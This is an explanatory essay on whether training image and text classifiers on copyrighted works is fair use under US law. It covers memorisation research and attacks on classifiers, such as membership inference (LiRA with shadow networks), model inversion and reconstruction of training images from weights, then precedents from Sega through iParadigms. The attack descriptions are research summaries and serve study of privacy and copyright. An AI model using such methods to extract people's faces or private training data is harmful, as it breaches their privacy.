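# Is training a classifier on copyrighted works fair use?

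## What is a classifier, and why does training one raise a copyright question?

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns an input to a category or gives it a score. Email providers use classifiers to catch spam, and cars use them to recognise stop signs in camera images. Engineers train a classifier on a large collection of examples, often photographs, texts or recordings made by other people, which they copy onto their own machines. Copyright protects most of those works, and in the United States a copyright owner has the exclusive right to reproduce the work. Engineers seldom have permission from every owner. If an owner sues, the engineers' main defence is fair use. Under section 107 of the US Copyright Act, a court weighs four factors to decide whether a use is fair, and may excuse copying that would otherwise infringe.

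Much of the recent litigation over AI and copyright concerns models that generate text or images. Classifiers generate neither, and some scholars, including Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey in *Fair Learning* (2021), have argued that copyright law should leave room for the copying needed to train such systems. On 29 September 2026, a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled on a closely related question in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026). It held that a start-up's use of a competitor's legal summaries to train its search engine was not fair use, even though the engine generated no new text. Law360, in *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, called it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

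### What goes in and what comes out

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) describes a classifier as a mathematical function that takes an input and returns one answer from a fixed list, always giving the same answer for the same input. Its example sorts pictures into cats and dogs. Given a photograph of an aeroplane, that classifier would still return "cat" or "dog", because those are the only answers on its list.

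A stop-sign detector is a classifier. It takes a frame from a car's camera and outputs "stop sign" or "no stop sign", usually with a score for how likely the answer is to be right. A picture generator takes a request such as "a stop sign at dusk, in the rain" and produces a new image. Repeating the request produces a different image, because countless images fit it and the software picks among them partly at random. Both models could have learned from the same street photographs, but only the generator outputs a picture, which might resemble one of those photographs or sell in its place.

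Because of that, lawyers tend to treat the two cases separately. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (Henderson et al., 2023) says that training a recommendation system or a search engine on copyrighted books would probably be fair use, and discusses a generative model trained on books as a separate problem.

Engineers call any model that estimates the probabilities behind its data "generative", even if it never produces a sentence. Lee and colleagues give the example of BERT, a language model that other programs use to turn words into lists of numbers. Copyright lawyers care more about what reaches the public, so they use the word for models that produce new text, images, sound or code. A non-generative system sorts, scores, ranks or retrieves without producing new expression. Classifiers are the main kind, and the search engine in the Third Circuit case, which returned passages from existing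 judicial opinions, is another.

Most people come across several classifiers a day. A spam filter estimates the probability that an incoming message is junk, based on messages that earlier users marked. Social networks use content-moderation models to predict whether a post breaks the rules. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025) gives the example of a moderation model whose training set includes social media posts, articles and books. In hospitals, software trained on older scans and radiologists' diagnoses of them scores new scans for signs of disease. A plagiarism detector compares a student's essay with an archive of earlier writing and returns a similarity score, so its operator has to keep whole works on file for as long as the service runs.

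### How a model learns from an example

A model contains parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The Copyright Office gives the example of the function 2x + 5, where the parameters are 2 and 5, and changing them changes which output goes with which input. A modern detector works the same way but has vastly more parameters. They start as random numbers, so the detector's answers are useless at first.

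The engineers then give the model an example from the training set, the collection it learns from. Each example has a label, the correct answer, such as "stop sign". The training program compares the model's answer with the label, measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over the whole training set, often many times. The parameters come to respond to features, which are measurable patterns in the input that help to predict the label, such as a red region with eight straight edges. The engineers want a model that works on signs outside the training set, and a model that had only memorised its training photographs would fail on those. Experiments are needed to determine how much of particular works a trained classifier nonetheless retains.

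Lemley and Casey call machines remarkably slow learners. A child might learn to recognize a stop sign after seeing two or three, but a detector needs thousands of pictures, taken in every sort of weather and from every angle, and some models need millions or billions. Training raises a copyright question because it requires so many pictures.

### Where the copies arise

Section 106 of the U.S. Copyright Act gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce the work in copies, so anyone else who does so needs permission or a defence. The Copyright Office examined AI training stage by stage and identified where developers make such copies. It was studying generative models, but developers of classifiers take the same early steps. A photograph of a street corner with a stop sign, which an amateur took and posted online, can illustrate these steps.

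To collect material, the developer runs a scraper, a program that automatically visits web pages and downloads what it finds. The downloaded file is the first copy. Developers often describe such material as "publicly available", which may mean only that it is on the internet and doesn't establish whether the photographer agreed to the copying.

*Storing.* The developer moves the file from the machine that scraped it to long-term storage. Each transfer to a new storage medium makes another copy.

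*Cleaning.* Software removes duplicates, mislabelled files and watermarked images. It keeps our photograph, crops it, converts it to a standard format and saves the result. This altered version is also a copy, and the Copyright Office says that changing a work during curation may implicate the owner's separate right to prepare derivative works.

To label the photograph, an annotator draws a box around the sign and types "stop sign". Adding this label does not copy the photograph. But the annotator has to see it, so if an outside firm does the labelling, the developer will usually send that firm a copy or give it access to one.

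*Feeding the model.* Training runs faster when the data sit close to the processors, so the developer copies the whole set again, to high-performance storage. The training program then loads the photographs into memory in small batches. It is less certain that these brief reproductions count as copies, because a copy under the Copyright Act must last for more than a transitory period. The Copyright Office contrasts two rulings. In 1993 the Ninth Circuit found a copy where software stayed in memory long enough for a technician to read an error log. In 2008 the Second Circuit found none where a buffer held each piece of a television programme for at most 1.2 seconds. Whether training batches count depends on the hardware and software, and it may hardly matter, because the developer has already made durable copies.

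Before training, engineers set aside some examples as a test set, because they can only measure a model fairly on pictures it wasn't trained on. The developer still copies these test photographs, even though they never change the model's parameters. Most developers also have a reason to keep the training set because, as Lemley and Casey point out, engineers need a lasting collection on which to try successive versions of a model.

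By now the amateur's photograph exists in at least four copies, perhaps six or more, and no driver will see any of them. If making those copies was infringement, deleting them afterwards would not undo it. The Copyright Office is firm on this and cites LAION-5B, a dataset of links to billions of online images, whose makers downloaded the pictures to process them and then discarded the files.

Lawyers call this intermediate copying, meaning copying during a process whose final product does not show the copied work. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) distinguishes it from copying in the model and in the model's output. A classifier outputs a label or a score. In the Copyright Office's view, the model's parameters can infringe only where they have retained substantial protected expression. That leaves the intermediate copies, which certainly exist and are not exempt from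 copyright law just because they stay out of sight.

### Why nearly every example belongs to someone

Few works are free of copyright, so a developer would find it hard to avoid the problem by choosing only those. Section 102 of the U.S. Code's copyright title protects any original work of authorship fixed in a tangible form, and both conditions are easy to meet. A work is original if its author made it independently with a minimal degree of creativity, and saving a file is enough to fix it. Protection starts as soon as the work is fixed, without any application, and normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Lemley and Casey observe that a person could hardly get through a day without creating several copyrighted works, such as emails, selfies and doodles. The law protects these works even though most have no commercial value.

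Copyright doesn't cover all training material. Opinions that federal judges write as part of their job carry no copyright, and neither do bare facts, so training a model only on past share prices may raise no copyright question (though a creative selection or arrangement of facts can have a copyright of its own). Neither exception covers the writing and photographs used to train a spam filter, a moderation model or a stop-sign detector.

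Getting permission is hard at this scale. The company that assembled a collection of photographs can license the collection, but it often cannot grant permission on behalf of the photographers, and most photographs carry no information about who owns them. The possible penalties are out of proportion to the value of any one picture. A court can award up to $150,000 per work, without proof of actual loss, if the owner registered the work in time. Most amateurs never register their photographs, but a training set with 10,000 registered photographs from a stock agency could in theory lead to an award of $1.5 billion.

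But copyright in a work does not cover everything in it. Section 102(b) excludes ideas, procedures, processes, systems, methods of operation, concepts, principles and discoveries, however an author describes or illustrates them. Courts apply the same rule to facts. Copyright protects expression, the particular way an author put something. In the street photograph, the expression lies in the angle, the framing and the choice of light. The photographer has no claim to the fact that stop signs are red, have eight sides and stand at junctions, even if the developer learned it from her picture. Likewise, the writer of an email owns its sentences but has no rights in the observation that the word "prize" appears more often in junk mail than in letters from friends.

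### Four factors and a burden

Under Section 107 of the same title of the U.S. Code, fair use is not infringement. The section lists four factors that a court must consider.

1. The purpose and character of the use: what the defendant used the work for, and whether the use was commercial.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work: copying a factual work is easier to excuse than copying a creative one.
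3. The amount and substantiality of the portion used: how much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was.
4. The effect on the market: whether the use harms the sales or the value of the work, now or potentially.

Judges weigh the fair use factors together on the facts of each case, and no single factor is decisive. Fair use is an affirmative defence, so the defendant carries the burden of proof. A developer may lose because it offers no evidence about how its model works or about the market for the works it copied.

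Under the first factor, courts focus mainly on whether a use is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original's. The Supreme Court narrowed this concept in 2023, in a case about Andy Warhol's silkscreen portrait of the musician Prince. Warhol had cropped, flattened and coloured a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation later licensed the result to a magazine. The Court found that this licence served substantially the same purpose as Goldsmith's photograph, so the first factor favoured her despite Warhol's changes. It also stressed that transformation is a matter of degree. For AI, the Copyright Office concludes that copying works into a training set is transformative only if the set will serve a transformative purpose, so a court has to consider what the finished model is for.

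### The argument, step by step

Those who defend the training of classifiers rely on exactly that. The library of the University of California, Berkeley, told the Copyright Office that training a model to predict or classify aspects of a work is a distinct purpose from reading or enjoying it, and a highly transformative one. Many lawyers call such copying non-expressive use, meaning that somebody copies a work for something other than its expression. Set out in full, with the factor on which each step bears, the argument goes like this:

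1. Training a classifier needs whole copies of many works, because the useful pattern may lie anywhere in them. The developer therefore takes no more than the purpose requires (third factor).
2. The model uses the copies to learn general patterns, which recur across thousands of works by different authors (first factor).
3. Copyright does not protect those patterns. They are facts or ideas, and section 102(b) leaves them free even when the works that display them are highly creative (first and second factors).
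4. Nothing protected reaches the user, who receives a label or a score (third and fourth factors).
5. So the copying has a different purpose from that of the works, and it replaces no sale, since nobody who wanted the photograph will settle for the words "stop sign" (first and fourth factors).

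## What does a trained classifier keep from the works it learned from?

The second step of that argument, that the model learns general patterns, is an engineering claim that researchers have tested repeatedly. It is true of most training pictures, but not all. A detector small enough to train by hand shows why.

### One training step by hand

Take a stop-sign detector with two features. A separate program measures how red an object is and how closely its outline matches an octagon, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The amateur's street photograph scores 0.9 for redness and 0.8 for shape, and its label is 1, meaning "stop sign". The detector has two parameters, one weight for each feature, and both start at zero. (Zero, in place of the usual random numbers, keeps the sums short.)

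To make a prediction, the detector multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results, and converts the total, z, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). Here z is 0, so the formula gives 0.5. The label is 1, so the error is 0.5.

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction was. According to *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), the most common loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. To lower this detector's loss, training adds to each weight the product of the learning rate (the size of the step, here 1), the error and the feature.

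- Redness: 0 + 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- Shape: 0 + 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40

If the detector gets the same photograph again, z is 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.725, and the prediction rises to about 0.67.

The weights contain nothing of the photographer's angle, framing or light, because the detector never received them. But each of the two weights is exactly half of the corresponding measurement of the photograph, so anyone who knew the learning rate and the starting point could calculate both measurements. After one example, the weights hold a complete record of everything the detector received.

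Each new example makes the earlier ones harder to recover from the weights. Suppose the next photograph is of a red van, with redness 0.9, shape 0.1 and label 0. The detector predicts 0.61, which is too high, so the rule lowers the weights, redness to about −0.10 and shape to about 0.34. Redness no longer counts in favour of a stop sign, which makes sense because many red things aren't stop signs. The two weights now combine four measurements, which nobody could recover from the weights alone. After 10,000 photographs, the weights would combine 20,000 measurements.

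Much larger networks work in a similar way. Their weights are a running sum of contributions from the training examples, and each example contributes more when the network's error on it is larger. For example, a stop sign that the detector already gets right barely changes the weights.

### Networks that find their own features

Engineers rarely choose the features themselves any more. A deep network starts from the raw pixels, and each layer computes new measurements from those of the layer before. Training adjusts the weights in every layer, which determines the features. This makes the copyright question harder, because the pixels contain the angle, framing and light as well as the sign.

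To study the learned features, researchers find the images that make a given unit respond most strongly, or trace a response back to the pixels that caused it. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a survey of such work on the most common type of image network, reports that early layers respond to edges and oriented bars, and later ones to textures and then to whole objects. It also describes these interpretations as subjective, because they usually depend on researchers looking at pictures and describing what they see.

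*Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) measured whether individual filters, the small pattern detectors inside a layer, respond to parts of objects, and found that filters in higher layers do so more. A network trained to recognise scenes scored 6.1 points lower on the study's detection measure than a network of the same design trained to detect objects. Networks seem to learn parts to the degree that their task requires them.

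That supports the defenders of classifiers. A stop-sign detector doesn't need a photographer's composition unless the composition helps predict the label. But the same principle can weaken their case, because training will also reward a peculiarity of one photograph if nothing else gets that photograph's label right. Finding an edge detector in a network doesn't show that the network contains only edge detectors.

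### Eighty bytes per picture

Defenders can also point to how small a classifier is compared with its training set. ResNet-50, for years a standard image classifier, has about 25.6 million parameters, which take up about 102 megabytes at 4 bytes each. Its usual training set, ImageNet, contains about 1.28 million photographs. That works out to about 80 bytes of parameters per photograph, about the length of one line of typed text. The average photograph in the set is a file of roughly 110 kilobytes, nearly 1,400 times as large.

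The calculation does prove that the network cannot contain its training set. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (Iurada, Bombari and colleagues, 2025) gives the general argument. Rebuilding n pictures of d pixel values each requires recovering d × n numbers, so a model needs at least about that many parameters. ResNet-50 normally takes in 150,528 values per picture, or about 193 billion for all of ImageNet, and has about one parameter for every 7,500 of those values.

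But the figure of 80 bytes is an average, so the network could keep much more of some pictures than of others. The same 102 megabytes would hold about 930 of the photographs in full, or about 33,000 uncompressed thumbnails of 32 by 32 pixels. ResNet-50 presumably doesn't use its capacity that way, since it needs the capacity for sorting, but the arithmetic doesn't rule it out. That matters because copyright protects each work separately. Iurada and colleagues make the same reservation about their own bound, which would not guarantee that a network has memorised none of its examples. They point to evidence that networks tend to memorise outliers.

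### What happens to rare pictures

Memorisation here means that the parameters retain information specific to one training example. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proposed in 2019 that accurate classifiers cannot avoid it. Collections of natural images have a long tail, meaning that a large share of the pictures show something rare or odd. If only one training picture shows a bobsled from behind in fog, a network cannot learn anything general about such views from it and must memorise that picture to classify similar ones correctly. Training also cannot reliably separate useful rare pictures from mislabelled ones, so the network memorises both.

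In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) measured how much a network memorises individual pictures. They defined a picture's memorisation score as the probability that a network labels it correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. A score near 0 means that the other pictures were enough to get the label right. A score near 1 means that the network gets the label right only if that picture was in the training set.

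The ImageNet scores are estimates from 2,000 ResNet-50 networks, each trained on a random 70 per cent of the photographs. Each photograph was therefore in the training set of about 1,400 networks and missing from about 600. About 32 per cent of the photographs, or some 400,000, scored 0.3 or more. Photographs with low scores were typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were odd, ambiguous or mislabelled.

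The memorised pictures also made the classifier more accurate. Removing them from the training set lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of randomly chosen pictures. In a smaller collection, CIFAR-100, the researchers removed only the memorised pictures that strongly affected how the classifier labelled particular test pictures. Overall accuracy fell by about 2.5 points, but accuracy on those test pictures fell from 72 to 45 per cent.

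This experiment, though, measures memory for the label. To label an odd picture correctly, the parameters must contain something that responds to that particular picture, but it could be like a fingerprint, which identifies a person without showing their face. The scores don't show that anyone could reconstruct the picture from the parameters.

Feldman and Zhang froze the learned features of a CIFAR-100 network and retrained only its last layer, again thousands of times. Only 38 pictures then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Most of the memorisation therefore happens in the learned features, which rules out the defence that a network consists of general features with a short list of exceptions added at the end.

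Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) trained 100 models on random subsets of a collection in which the digit 9 was rare, and found that memorisation scores for the rare examples were high but very uneven. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which a model recognises a typical handwritten 3 by the signal it shares with other 3s, and an atypical one by the noise peculiar to that example.

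*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested a training method that suppresses memorisation on a version of ImageNet with some classes deliberately thinned out. The network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training pictures. On larger classes, accuracy sometimes improved and sometimes didn't. A hospital with forty scans of a rare tumour therefore probably needs memorisation, while a developer with thousands of stop sign pictures can perhaps do without it.

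### Telling whether a picture was in the training set

A membership inference attack is a method for deciding whether a particular example was in a model's training set. The simplest version relies on the loss. Training lowers the loss on the training images, so an image with a low loss is more likely to be one of them. Carlini and colleagues tried this on a network trained on 25,000 small images, using 25,000 others for comparison. The method was right 60 per cent of the time overall, but only 48 per cent of the time among the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss, where it should be most reliable.

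The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, tests whether a picture was in a network's training set. The attacker trains "shadow" networks, some with the picture and some without, and records each group's loss on it. The attacker then checks which group's losses the target network's loss more closely resembles. At very low false-alarm rates, LiRA identified ten times as many training pictures as earlier attacks.

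*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) examined 13 influential attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. On ImageNet, LiRA detected 0.85 per cent of the training pictures with a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per cent, and another attack detected 27.7 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. Both target classifiers were weak by current standards, with test accuracy of 65 and 67.5 per cent, while the best classifiers reach about 95. LiRA's target had also fitted all of its training pictures, and the attack needs between 32 and 256 shadow networks. No attack in the review was at once reliable, modest in its computing needs and successful against an accurate network that had not overfitted, meaning one that did nearly as well on new pictures as on its training pictures.

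Jebreel and colleagues conclude that these attacks pose only a weak threat to privacy, which seems fair. In a copyright case, a hit would be evidence that the developer copied the picture while collecting and storing training data, a stage at which the developer had usually made several copies anyway. It would recover none of the picture's expression. In *ImpMIA*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025) present a method that doesn't use shadow networks. It needs the network's weights and a pool of candidate pictures that includes at least part of the training set. One use they suggest is checking whether a developer trained on one's own collection, which might be useful to a photo agency.

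### Getting pictures back out

Under the US Copyright Act, an object counts as a copy of a work if people can perceive the work from it, directly or with the aid of a machine. So whether a network's weights count as a copy of a picture depends largely on whether anyone can recover the picture from them.

*Robust Privacy* (2026) traces model inversion, the older technique, to work by Fredrikson and colleagues, who recovered recognisable faces from a face classifier by querying it and using its confidence scores. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains that attackers now take a separate image generator that can already produce faces and adjust its input until the classifier is as confident as possible that the generated face belongs to a particular person.

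Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, attacked a large face classifier that had no special protection. An independent classifier recognised the intended person in 97 per cent of the resulting images, compared with 82 per cent for the standard version of the attack. Against one well-regarded defence, changing the attack's loss function and step size raised the success rate from 10.5 to 69 per cent. Several defences had apparently looked strong because nobody had attacked them properly. The attacker needs the network's weights, plenty of other face data and an image generator.

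Inverting a face classifier produces a likeness of the person, but usually not any particular photograph of them. This can seriously breach the person's privacy without infringing copyright, because a person's appearance is a fact that no photographer owns. The conclusion would change if the class were itself a protected work. For example, inverting a classifier with a category for one cartoon character might produce something close to that character.

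Recovering actual training pictures is harder. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, were the first to do it for a substantial part of a classifier's training set. They started from a theorem about what happens to certain networks after very long training. The parameters settle close to a weighted sum with one term per training picture:

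θ = λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₙgₙ

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, gᵢ for the direction in which picture i pushes them, and λᵢ for how much that picture counts. As in the pencil detector, the weights are built up from one contribution per example. λᵢ is zero for all but the borderline pictures, which the network classifies by the smallest margin.

The researchers knew θ and tried to recover the pictures from it. They began with random noise in place of the pictures, calculated the sum, and adjusted the noise and the λs until the sum came close to θ. Their network had three layers and had been trained for a million passes over 500 small colour images, labelled as animals or vehicles. They recovered dozens of the images, slightly noisy but plainly the same pictures. Ordinary model inversion on the same sort of network produced only blurs.

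So a classifier's weights can contain its training pictures. But this network had about 4 million parameters for 500 pictures, or about 33 kilobytes of parameters for each 3-kilobyte picture, while ResNet-50 has 80 bytes for each 110-kilobyte picture.

### How far reconstruction reaches

Researchers have extended the method to other networks since 2022. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) applied it to classifiers with more than two classes and to training sets of 5,000 images. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) applied it to transfer learning, in which a developer takes a network that someone else trained and adapts it to a new task. This is closer to ordinary practice, since developers often adapt networks using small collections of their own. The paper found that larger training sets and smaller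 models reduce the risk of reconstruction.

Iurada and colleagues identified the rule behind such findings. In their experiments, whole training sets became recoverable once the network had more parameters than the total number of pixel values in the training images. With ten times as many parameters as pixel values, the reconstructions of 100 images were almost impossible to tell from the originals. They repeated the result on deeper networks, but with only 10 images. Golbari and colleagues surveyed earlier attacks of this kind and reported that they worked on at most a few thousand training examples and mostly on simple networks.

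The attack also has a problem in principle, because the equation has infinitely many false solutions, as Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage*. Merging two pictures into one, or splitting one into two, produces a new set that fits the weights just as well. Without some prior knowledge of the data, an attacker can't tell the real training set from these alternatives. Refael and colleagues also found that longer training made networks harder to attack, whereas Haim and colleagues had seen reconstructions improve with more training. The difference may come from how much each attacker knew beforehand.

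The false solutions would be a bigger problem for someone trying to steal training images than for a photographer who sues, because she can compare the results with her original. But she could not fairly start the search from her own picture. Refael and colleagues found that searches starting far from the training data end far from it, and a search starting at her original could well end there even if the network had kept nothing of it.

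Scale seems to weaken membership inference too. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA against language models of up to a billion parameters. They measured how often it ranked a training text above a text from outside the training set. Random guessing would score 0.5, and LiRA stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Those models generate text, and people have extracted passages of books directly from some of them, which isn't possible with a classifier because it doesn't output text.

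### What reaches the user

A user who queries a classifier thousands of times still gets only labels and scores. *Robust Privacy* reports that attackers have used these for model inversion, sometimes with labels alone, but the result is again a typical member of a class. The reconstructions by Haim and colleagues all started from the weights, which the user of a spam filter never receives.

Some simpler classifiers, however, keep more than general patterns, whatever their users normally see. A nearest-neighbour classifier sorts a new picture by finding the most similar pictures in its training set, so it has to keep them all. Kernel methods, an older family of models, also compare each input with stored training examples, and *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) reports that queries are enough to reconstruct those examples.

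A developer can also publish the network itself. Anyone who downloads it has the weights, which are the main thing needed to reconstruct training images. This probably exposes very little when a large network was trained on a million photographs, but it might expose some of the pictures when a small one was adapted to a few hundred.

The defence therefore needs to word its second step carefully. For a typical photograph in a large training set, "the model learned general patterns" is close to literally true, and the memorisation scores support it. For a rare photograph it isn't, and the developer can only make the weaker claim that what the network kept is specific to the picture but nobody has shown how to reconstruct the picture from it at that scale. That could change, since attacks have improved before. Because the defendant carries the burden of proof, a developer with a small or unusual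 training set would be wise to measure what its classifier has memorised rather than rely on the 80 bytes. The claim that users see only a label or a score is much stronger, because for most classifiers it depends on the design of the product and holds even where the network has memorised a picture.

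## Which earlier court decisions support the argument?

No appeals court had ruled on training before ROSS, so defenders of classifiers rely on older decisions about other machines that copied whole works and showed the public little or nothing of them. The works were game software, photographs, school essays and library books. Most of these decisions came from federal appeals courts, whose rulings bind only the lower courts in their own region, though judges elsewhere may follow them. Only Supreme Court rulings bind judges nationwide. The Ninth Circuit covers the West Coast, the Fourth Circuit runs from Maryland to South Carolina, and the Second Circuit includes New York.

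### Copying code to learn how a console works

In the early 1990s Accolade, an independent game publisher, wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console. It gave up on a licence because Sega insisted on being the exclusive manufacturer of all Accolade's games. Sega's cartridges held their programs as object code, the ones and zeros that a chip reads. Accolade's engineers bought a console and three cartridges, translated the object code into a form that programmers can read (disassembly), and studied what the three programs had in common. They wrote a manual on how a game must communicate with the console, then used it to write their own games. According to Accolade, the only Sega code in those games was a header of 20 to 25 bytes, in programs of 500,000 bytes or more. Players saw nothing of Sega's in the games except a three-second message crediting Sega, which led to a separate trademark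 dispute.

In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc.* (1992), Judge Reinhardt, writing for the Ninth Circuit, rejected Accolade's argument that intermediate copies can't infringe unless the finished product does. The Copyright Act gives owners rights over copies at every stage, and Accolade's printouts and computer files were copies. This part of the ruling hurts developers of classifiers, who need a defence such as fair use for their own intermediate copies.

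Accolade won on fair use. Copyright doesn't protect how the console worked, but people can't read object code, so nobody could learn how it worked without also copying Sega's expression. Ruling that copying unfair would have given Sega a monopoly over functions that only a patent can protect, and Sega held no patent on the console. Accolade's commercial motive counted for little because it had copied the code only to study it. The court accepted that Accolade's games would compete with Sega's, but it reasoned that players often buy more than one game and that copyright doesn't entitle an owner to keep rivals out. Copying entire programs weighed slightly against Accolade. According to the treatise Digital Law Online, another appeals court, the Federal Circuit, had approved the same kind of copying about a month earlier.

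Under the ruling, disassembly must be the only way to reach the unprotected elements, and the copier must have a legitimate reason for wanting them. A classifier developer would struggle to meet the first condition literally. Reinhardt pointed out that the unprotected parts of most functional works are in plain view, like the bookkeeping system in an accounting textbook. The shape of a stop sign is also in plain view, and the developer could photograph some signs itself. The developer's best reply is that the pattern it needs shows only across thousands of photographs, and software can't measure it without loading them all. In 2025 the trial judge in the ROSS case, Stephanos Bibas, refused to apply the code decisions because ROSS could have reached the ideas without copying.

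The Ninth Circuit loosened its test eight years later. Connectix sold the Virtual Game Station, a program for playing PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. To build it, engineers copied the BIOS, the software built into Sony's console, and ran it alongside their own unfinished program, making a new copy whenever they restarted a computer. The finished product contained no Sony code. The trial court barred Connectix from selling it, partly because, in the court's view, the engineers should only have studied the BIOS, not used it to develop a product.

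In *Sony Computer Entertainment Inc. v. Connectix Corp.* (2000), Judge Canby wrote that the distinction between studying and using was artificial, and lifted the ban. Sony had also argued that the engineers could have made far fewer copies. The court assumed this was true but found it irrelevant, because the necessity requirement applied to the method and not to the number of times the engineers used it. Both points help developers of classifiers, who use a training set repeatedly.

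The court also accepted that Sony might lose console sales. It found the Virtual Game Station "modestly transformative" and therefore a legitimate competitor, whose success copyright law does not forbid. No other decision in this line of cases is as tolerant of competition. But the ruling depends heavily on the BIOS being software with functions that nobody could examine without copying it, which is not true of photographs and essays.

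### Small pictures that point to large ones

The image-search decisions concern ordinary creative works. Leslie Kelly took photographs of the American West and showed them on his website. Arriba Soft ran a search engine that displayed its results as pictures. Its software copied 35 of Kelly's photographs at full size, made small, low-resolution thumbnails to show users, and deleted the full-size files.

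In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corporation* (2003), the Ninth Circuit found that Arriba's thumbnails served a different function from Kelly's photographs, despite his objection that they were exact copies that added nothing. The photographs offered an aesthetic experience, while the thumbnails helped people find things. Judge Nelson contrasted this with converting a music CD to MP3 files, since people listen to both for entertainment.

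The creative nature of the photographs weighed slightly in Kelly's favour. The third factor, the amount copied, favoured neither side, because Arriba had to copy each photograph whole for users to recognise it. The thumbnails didn't harm Kelly's sales, because they blurred when enlarged and anyone who wanted a usable picture would have to visit his site. The court left open whether Arriba could display the photographs at full size, because neither party had asked for a ruling on that.

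Perfect 10, which sold pictures of nude models to subscribers, had a better argument about its market. Google's image search showed thumbnails of Perfect 10's pictures, which other websites had posted without permission. The company had also licensed another firm to sell small versions for mobile phones, and the trial judge thought Google's free thumbnails would probably hurt those sales. In *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2007), Judge Ikuta disagreed. She wrote that Google's use was highly transformative because a search engine turns a picture into a "pointer" to a source of information. She considered the harm hypothetical because the trial judge had not found that anyone had downloaded a thumbnail to a phone, so the fourth factor favoured neither side. The case was at an early stage, and the court decided only that Google was likely to succeed with its defence.

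A classifier's labels reveal less of a picture than thumbnails do, so in that respect a classifier is easier to defend as fair use. But the court in Kelly's case expected the search engine to send people to his website, where he sold advertising space, books and travel packages. A stop-sign detector doesn't send anyone to the photographers whose pictures it was trained on. Google's software also didn't learn from the pictures. It couldn't recognise them, and matched each search with the text that accompanied them.

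### The plagiarism checker

Turnitin, a service that iParadigms sold to schools, is the closest older case to a classifier. It stored whole essays by some students in order to score essays by others. According to Judge Traxler (2009), who wrote for a unanimous panel of the Fourth Circuit, the software made a digital fingerprint of each uploaded essay and used it to compare the essay with web pages, journal articles and earlier student essays. The teacher then received an Originality Report, which estimated what percentage of the essay was not original, and could investigate further. Turnitin stored the essay only if the school chose the archiving option. At the time of the lawsuit, about 7,000 institutions subscribed, and the service received about 125,000 papers a day.

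Four high-school students sued over the archiving. Their schools, in Virginia and Arizona, gave a zero to anyone who didn't submit work through Turnitin. To prepare for the lawsuit, the students' lawyer registered the copyright in each paper shortly before they submitted it. Three of the students attached a note objecting to the archiving. The fourth submitted his paper through a university course in California, using a password the lawyer had found on the internet.

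The trial court held that the students had accepted the website's terms, which limited iParadigms' liability, when they clicked "I Agree". It also held that the archiving was fair use. The appeals court ruled for iParadigms on fair use alone and declined to decide whether the contract was valid.

In *A. V. v. iParadigms, LLC* (2009), the students objected under every fair use factor, and most of their objections would come up again in a lawsuit over a classifier. Under the first factor, they stressed that iParadigms earned millions from a database that grew with every essay. The Fourth Circuit counted this against the company but gave it less weight because the use was transformative. The students argued that the use couldn't be transformative because Turnitin stored their essays whole and unaltered. The court called this argument "clearly misguided", because a use can be transformative in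 function or purpose without changing the work. Turnitin's purpose was to detect and discourage plagiarism, which had nothing to do with what the essays expressed.

They also showed that students could defeat Turnitin by paraphrasing and that it sometimes missed word-for-word copying. The court considered these flaws irrelevant, because a use can have a different purpose from the original work even if it doesn't achieve that purpose perfectly. If other courts agree, a classifier's mistakes won't cause its developer to lose on the first fair use factor.

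Under the second factor, the students pointed out that their papers were unpublished and included fiction and poetry, which copyright protects most strongly. Unpublished works normally get extra protection because authors have the right to decide when their work first appears. But iParadigms published nothing, its employees read none of the papers, and there was no evidence that it had sent them to anyone except the students' own teachers. The software compared only typed characters, which had nothing to do with the creative side of the fiction and poetry. The court agreed with the trial judge that this factor favoured neither side. It also agreed that the third factor was neutral because Turnitin, though it copied practically everything, used the copies only for comparison.

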